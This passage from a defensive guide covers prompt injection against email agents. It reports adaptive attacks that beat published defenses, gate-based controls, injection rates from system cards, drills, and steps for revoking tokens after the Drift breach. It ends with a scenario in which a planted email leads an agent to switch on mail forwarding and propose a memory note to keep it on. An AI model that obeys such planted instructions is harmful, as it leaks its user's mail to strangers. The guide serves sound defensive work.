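In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading the older method had been. They took 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. Their automated attacker proposed a text, observed how the system responded, kept what worked best and revised it. Some of the defenses were for jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. These are the main results for prompt injection:

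| Defense | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off untrusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95%, from as low as 1% with fixed attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96%, from 2% with fixed attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
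| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, so these rates don't predict how often a criminal's first email will work. They do show that the original near-zero scores were not evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

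All 12 defenses depended on a model recognizing or resisting hostile text. None was a gate like the one around Maya's agent, which enforces fixed rules on actions.

### Adapting an attack to a gate

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack adapted to Progent, the gate whose rules a model can write and update. "Out-of-band" in the title refers to any control that runs outside the model. The attack targeted Progent's weakest point by presenting the harmful action as a routine, authorized step, to try to get the rule-writing model to loosen the rules and permit it.

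They used AgentDojo's banking, chat and office accounts, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer. These are averages over three runs:

| Set-up | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one, as we would expect with a gate. An attacker can get past a filter by trying different wordings until the filter misjudges one, but wording has no effect on a fixed rule that allows payments only to the print shop. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules already permit, change the rules, or mislead the person who approves exceptions. ROPE's fixed check also held when an automated attacker kept rewriting its injections.

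But there is much less evidence for the gate than there is against filters. Narisetty and colleagues tried one hand-written attack, and they suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey it. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which is the obvious next step against a gate. They also work for a company that is building security tools on the same principle. With the gate in place, the agent completed far fewer tasks, and each one required about 15 times as many calls to a model.

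The office account shows why Maya needs to test her agent without the gate as well as with it. No attack succeeded there even with Progent switched off, because the small model answered the user's question and ignored the planted text. A researcher who tested only the protected agent might have wrongly credited Progent with stopping every attack.

### Injection rates in system cards

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They are useful for tracking one company's progress on one test, but they need to be read with the number of attempts beside them:

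| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | Up to 15 per case | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Up to 15 per case | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | Up to 15 per case | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
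| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's tests with instructions planted in content | Average over all attempts | 3.77% |

The figures for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 come from The Decoder, which also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for GPT-5.6 come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

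Both companies have released newer models. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. In a later clarification about alignment tests, the card warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings; the same limit applies to injection tests.

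Google has given buyers less information. For Gemini 3, it published relative improvements without the underlying rates, VentureBeat reports. Outside tests provide some of the missing information. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old.

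These numbers are a poor basis for ranking companies. In the Gray Swan competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid the action from its user, which most tests don't require. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another test using Gray Swan's attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, about nine times its rate in the competition.

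The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over attempts, while Anthropic's 2.0% is the share of cases in which any of 15 attempts worked. Measured Anthropic's way, OpenAI's figure would still be 3.77% if the same cases failed every time, but about 44% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. We can't tell from the published average which is closer to the truth, and the two companies used different attacks anyway.

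### What a clean result proves

Suppose Maya's agent resists every planted email in 300 independent trials. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that reasonably fits the result, she can look for the rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

This is called the 95% upper bound. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which works well for all but the smallest tests. The exact bounds show how little a short test can rule out:

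| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 169, as in LivePI with the defense | 1.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A 1% failure rate sounds small, but Maya's agent may receive many hostile emails. If each of 20 emails independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The trials need to be independent. Three hundred copies of one email don't count as 300 independent trials, because they mostly test the same weakness again. Failures also tend to cluster in certain cases. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded within 100 attempts about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Some cases evidently resisted every attempt. Someone whose daily work resembles one of the other cases may therefore face a higher risk than the 4.7% average.

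The bound doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts. It applies only to emails drawn from the same pool as the test emails, and an attacker has no reason to stick to that pool. Suppose one wording in 100,000 would mislead the agent. Maya would almost certainly miss it in 300 random trials, but an attacker can use each refusal to improve the next attempt. A wording that succeeds may then work nearly every time, and against every other user of the same product.

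Maya can test fixed rules more efficiently than she can test a model. If software compares a payee with a list, the same input gives the same answer each time, so she needs only one trial for each condition and each route into the account. She might try to pay the print shop $79, then $81, then pay an unknown payee $1, and repeat the same payments through the browser. She can learn more about the gate from a few dozen such checks than she can about the model from hundreds of emails. She would still have to worry about harmful actions that the rules allow.

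### Drills for confirmations and alerts

When the gate holds an action, Maya decides what happens next, so a test that stops at the hold doesn't cover her decision. Narisetty and colleagues recommend that tests record how often a system asks for approval and include attempts to deceive the person who answers. Maya can do both with planted approval requests.

The user or her product could set the approval gate to insert one or two false requests a month, at random times. A false request might propose sending a dummy contract to an address she has never used. It should look like a real request, and approving it should do nothing except tell her that it was a drill. Ten drills are too few to give a reliable error rate, but if she approves two of the first ten, that is a good reason to make new addresses more prominent or to cut the number of routine requests.

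The drills should also include unusual but legitimate requests, such as a first invoice to a new client. Otherwise she could get a perfect score by refusing anything unfamiliar. Drills must stay rare, and she has to treat every suspicious request as real, because getting used to assuming that such requests are probably drills would make her less safe.

A friend can test the harder case by posing as "Tom at the studio" from a new address and asking for the draft. Maya passes if she calls Tom on a number she already has. She should also test the approval process herself by letting a request expire, replacing an attachment after approval and asking the agent to press the approve button. No email should be sent in any of these tests.

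For alerts, Maya can make a harmless change and time the response:

1. She creates a filter that forwards mail from one test address to her own second mailbox.
2. She waits for the alert on her phone. With hourly checks, it should arrive within about an hour.
3. She presses "Undo", then looks at Gmail's settings page to confirm that the filter is gone.
4. She sends a message from the test address and makes sure that no copy reaches the second mailbox.

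She can repeat this with a shared link to an empty file, a note in the agent's memory and a scheduled task that does nothing. She should also switch off the program that monitors her settings to check whether she would notice. Without an alert that it has stopped, she could mistake a failure for a month without problems. A short daily message confirming that the program ran would solve this.

An organization needs these drills even more, because real cases are too rare to learn from. In the earlier example of 10,000 mailboxes, a hostile forwarding change occurred about seven times a year. The security team could plant ten harmless changes in a month, without telling the analysts which ones, and record how many the analysts find and how long each takes. If the analysts find six, the team would then trace the other four. A detection rule may have filtered them out, an analyst may have closed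 the alert unread, or the mailbox owner may have confirmed a change they never made.

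## Responding to a misled agent or a stolen token

When an alert turns out to be real, Maya usually can't tell at first whether someone has stolen a token or misled her agent. She shouldn't wait to find out, because a thief could be copying her mail. Her first steps therefore have to work in both cases, and she can look for the cause once nobody can do more damage.

### The steps in order

1. Pause the agent, including its scheduled tasks and queued messages. This takes one tap, and a misled agent that keeps running could reverse anything Maya does next.
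2. Revoke the agent's grants at each service that issued a token, and lock the payment card. A thief with a copied token can carry on while the agent is paused.
3. End the browser sessions, since revoking a token doesn't sign anyone out of a website. Maya has to do this at each site, including the print shop.
4. Save the gate's log, the agent's memory and task list, and screenshots of the mail settings. The remaining steps change or erase this evidence.
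5. Reverse persistent changes, such as forwarding rules, filters, delegates and shared links. An intruder who was still signed in could put them back, so this comes after step 3.
6. Review everything the account sent, shared, deleted and paid since the first suspicious entry in the log.
7. Warn the people affected, whom Maya can identify only after the review. She should phone them if there is any chance that a thief is still reading her mail.
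8. Remove planted notes, scheduled tasks and the message that caused them. They do nothing while the agent is paused, but they have to be gone before it restarts.
9. Reconnect the agent with narrower access than before.

A forwarding rule leaks mail for as long as it is active, so Maya should take a screenshot of it and turn it off as soon as she has paused the agent. If money has gone to a stranger, she should call her bank immediately.

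An organization can take some of these steps at once. Google's *Identify and secure compromised accounts* tells administrators to begin by suspending the user, which resets the account's sign-in cookies and OAuth tokens. Suspension also keeps the employee from working until the administrator restores the account, and it may not end sessions on other companies' websites.

### Where the two cases part

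Pausing the agent doesn't stop a thief who has copied Maya's mail token, because Gmail accepts the token until she revokes it there.

Reconnecting the agent doesn't necessarily cancel the stolen token either. Google allows up to 100 refresh tokens per account for each app, so a new one can exist alongside the old one. Microsoft doesn't revoke an old refresh token when an app exchanges it for a new one. So Maya has to remove the agent's access completely before she grants it again. If the thief took the token for her account with the agent's maker, as in Wardle's attack on Muse, she also has to remove any malware and end her sessions on that account.

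Revoking the token stops a misled agent only until Maya reconnects it, so she has to remove the planted email and any planted memory notes before then. She should remove them herself, because no model in the CarryoverBench tests removed a planted entry, even when it had permission to. If her product doesn't let her view the agent's memory, she has to reset all of it or leave the agent disconnected.

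### What a password change revokes

Changing the password is many people's first response, but its effect on an agent depends on the provider and the type of token.

Whether changing a Google account's password revokes an app's tokens depends on the app's scopes. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, the change cancels both the access and refresh tokens of apps that use mail scopes. A mail program with an open IMAP connection can stay connected until its access token expires, usually within an hour. Scripts built on Apps Script, Google's automation tool, keep their access.

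Tokens that cover only calendars, contacts or Drive files keep working after a Google password change, as Notebookcheck's *Your new Google password does not lock out the old apps* explains. If Maya connected her mail and calendar separately, a new password would disconnect the agent from her mail but could leave it connected to her calendar.

For Microsoft work accounts, the effect of a password change on an app's tokens depends on the kind of app. An agent that runs on its maker's servers is usually a "confidential client", an app that can keep a secret of its own. Its tokens stay active when the user changes the password. An administrator's password reset cancels them if it is done in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center, but not in the Azure portal. Revoking the user's refresh tokens directly works for every kind of app.

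| | Google | Microsoft work account |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent's mail token after the user changes the password | Canceled | Still works |
| Hosted agent's calendar-only token after the same change | Still works | Still works |
| Life of an access token | Usually 1 hour | 1 hour by default, up to 28 hours in some apps |
| Life of a refresh token | Ends after six months without use | 90 days for most apps, with a new token at each use |

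An agent that runs every morning never reaches either refresh-token limit, so waiting for its access to expire is not a plan.

Access tokens can keep working briefly after access is revoked. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077* says that Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked and by default expire after an hour. Microsoft has since added continuous access evaluation, which lets Exchange, Teams and SharePoint reject a user's tokens before they expire. Microsoft says this can take up to 15 minutes. Only apps that support this system receive 28-hour tokens. With other apps, an administrator should assume that a thief could keep reading mail for up to an hour.

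Google's linked apps page lists the apps connected to Maya's account. Under "Access to your Google Account", she can select the agent, see what it can access and remove that access. A separate page lists her devices and sessions. If she uses Gemini, she also has to check its connected apps in the Gemini settings, because the linked apps page doesn't cover them.

Google Workspace administrators can list and revoke tokens by user and app on the Security page, according to Google's *How authorized access works*. Microsoft Entra administrators can find apps under "Enterprise applications" in the admin center and end a user's sessions with the "Revoke Session" button on that user's profile page. Entra can't end a session issued by another company's website, so the website has to do it.

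Maya also has to ask the agent's maker to delete any data it has already copied.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many connected it to Salesforce, which stores customer records, and Drift's maker, Salesloft, held the tokens for those connections. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the GitHub account containing Salesloft's code between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens.

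*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used these tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. The attacker's own programs, not a misled chatbot, were sending the tokens to Salesforce, so pausing the chatbot wouldn't have helped.

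The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, according to the same publication, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true number is probably between the two.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft initially said customers who hadn't connected Salesforce were safe. But on August 28, Google confirmed that the attacker had also accessed a very small number of Workspace mailboxes on August 9, using tokens from Drift's email integration. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially stolen.

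Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally. Customers who had connected a service with an API key, which is a long-lived password for software, had to revoke the key themselves at that service.

The victims had a good deal to check:

- Which services they had connected to Drift.
- Whether those services' logs contained internet addresses or program names linked to the attacker.
- Which Salesforce queries the attacker had run, and so which records the attacker had taken.
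- Whether those records contained passwords or keys, which the victims then had to replace.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that the attacker first entered its Salesforce system on August 12 and exported the text of its support cases on August 17 in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the breach on August 23, three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. It disabled the Drift connection, disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce, and later reconnected them with new credentials and stricter controls.

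Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the credentials inside the stolen text. Cloudflare searched that text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers could have pasted into support requests. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them, but it replaced them all and notified affected customers on September 2. If a thief copied Maya's mailbox, she would also have to search it for passwords.

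Cloudflare was notified late, but some companies investigated without waiting for a warning. Elastic, for example, received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated and found that the attacker could have accessed one email account.

### What the log has to record

Gmail may attribute an action to Maya whether she or her agent took it. To tell them apart afterward, she needs these details:

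| What the log records | What Maya can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The app or session that made the request | Whether it used the agent's token, her browser or a new sign-in |
| The internet address it came from | Whether someone used the agent's token from another machine |
| What started the task, and on which device | Whether she asked for it, a timer started it or someone else gave the command |
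| The messages, files and pages the agent had read | What could have misled it |
| The exact action, the gate's decision and the result | What happened, regardless of what the agent reports |
| Who approved the action, and on which device | Whether she agreed to it |
| The old and new value of any setting | What to restore |

Comparing the mail service's log with the gate's log is the best way to tell whether a token was stolen or the agent was misled. An action that appears only in the mail service's log bypassed the gate, which suggests a stolen token or session. An action in both logs came through the agent, but a thief using a stolen account could have commanded it, so the gate also has to record which device each command came from.

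IP addresses are particularly useful for agents that run on their maker's servers. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift used and told its partners to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Checking addresses doesn't help if the agent runs on Maya's laptop, because her own requests come from the same address. Giving the agent its own mailbox makes its messages easier to identify.

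The log should identify each token by a reference number, since a log containing working tokens would be worth stealing. It also has to be stored where neither the agent nor anyone using its token can delete it. The attacker deleted the Salesforce export job after copying Cloudflare's data, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

The attacker was in Salesloft's GitHub account about five months before the thefts from Salesforce began, so logs kept for only 30 days would have missed the start of the intrusion. Google Workspace administrators can see up to six months of sign-ins, but Maya's personal account gives her less detail, so she should keep the gate's log for at least six months.

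### Maya's morning after a forwarding alert

On the afternoon of Monday, November 30, 2026, Maya signs in to Gmail in her agent's browser so the agent can find an old attachment, and she forgets to sign out. Her gate blocks changes to mail settings only when the agent makes them through the mail tool.

The first two entries below are events that she reconstructs later from the logs.

| Tuesday, December 1 | What happens |
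|---|---|
| 6:10 a.m. | The morning run opens an email that appears to come from the company hosting Maya's website. It asks her to add a backup forwarding address before a server move. |
| 6:21 | The agent has added the address in Gmail, and a stranger has clicked Google's confirmation link. The agent turns forwarding on. |
| 7:00 | The hourly check finds the new address. Maya's software pauses the agent and sends an alert to her phone. |
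| 7:06 | Maya knows that she didn't make the change. She makes sure the pause covers two replies due to go out at 8:30, takes a screenshot of the forwarding settings and presses "Undo". |
| 7:10 | On her own laptop, she removes the agent's access to her mail, calendar and files, then locks the payment card. |
| 7:20 | She takes a screenshot of her Google sessions, signs out the agent's browser and changes her password. She also ends the agent's sessions at the print shop and the client's project site. |
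| 7:40 | She copies the gate's log, the agent's memory and its task list to a drive the agent can't reach. |
| 8:00 | The gate's log shows the agent opening the email at 6:10 and Gmail's settings page shortly afterward. Her Google account shows no unfamiliar sign-in. She concludes that the email probably misled the agent. |
| 8:30 | She checks her filters, delegates, recovery details, app passwords and shared links, and finds no other changes. |
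| 9:00 | She reviews sent mail, the trash, shared files and payments. Two messages arrived while forwarding was on, a newsletter and a client's unreleased packaging design. |
| 9:30 | She phones the client to explain what leaked and when. |
| 10:00 | She saves a copy of the false email and deletes it from her inbox. The gate is holding a memory note that tells the agent to keep the backup address switched on, and she refuses it. |
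| 11:00 | She reconnects the agent with permission to read mail but not to send it, and removes the browser from the morning run. |
| 11:15 | She sends a harmless version of the email from a test address and starts the run by hand. The agent summarizes the message, and her forwarding settings don't change. |

If Maya had approved the memory note without reading it, the agent might have tried to turn forwarding on again the next time it had a signed-in browser, which could have undone much of this work.

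If the gate had logged no agent activity around 6:21, Maya would have suspected a stolen password or browser session, because an ordinary Gmail token can't add a forwarding address. She would have had to check her laptop for malware before typing a new password on it, and assume that the thief had read the whole mailbox, not just the two forwarded messages.
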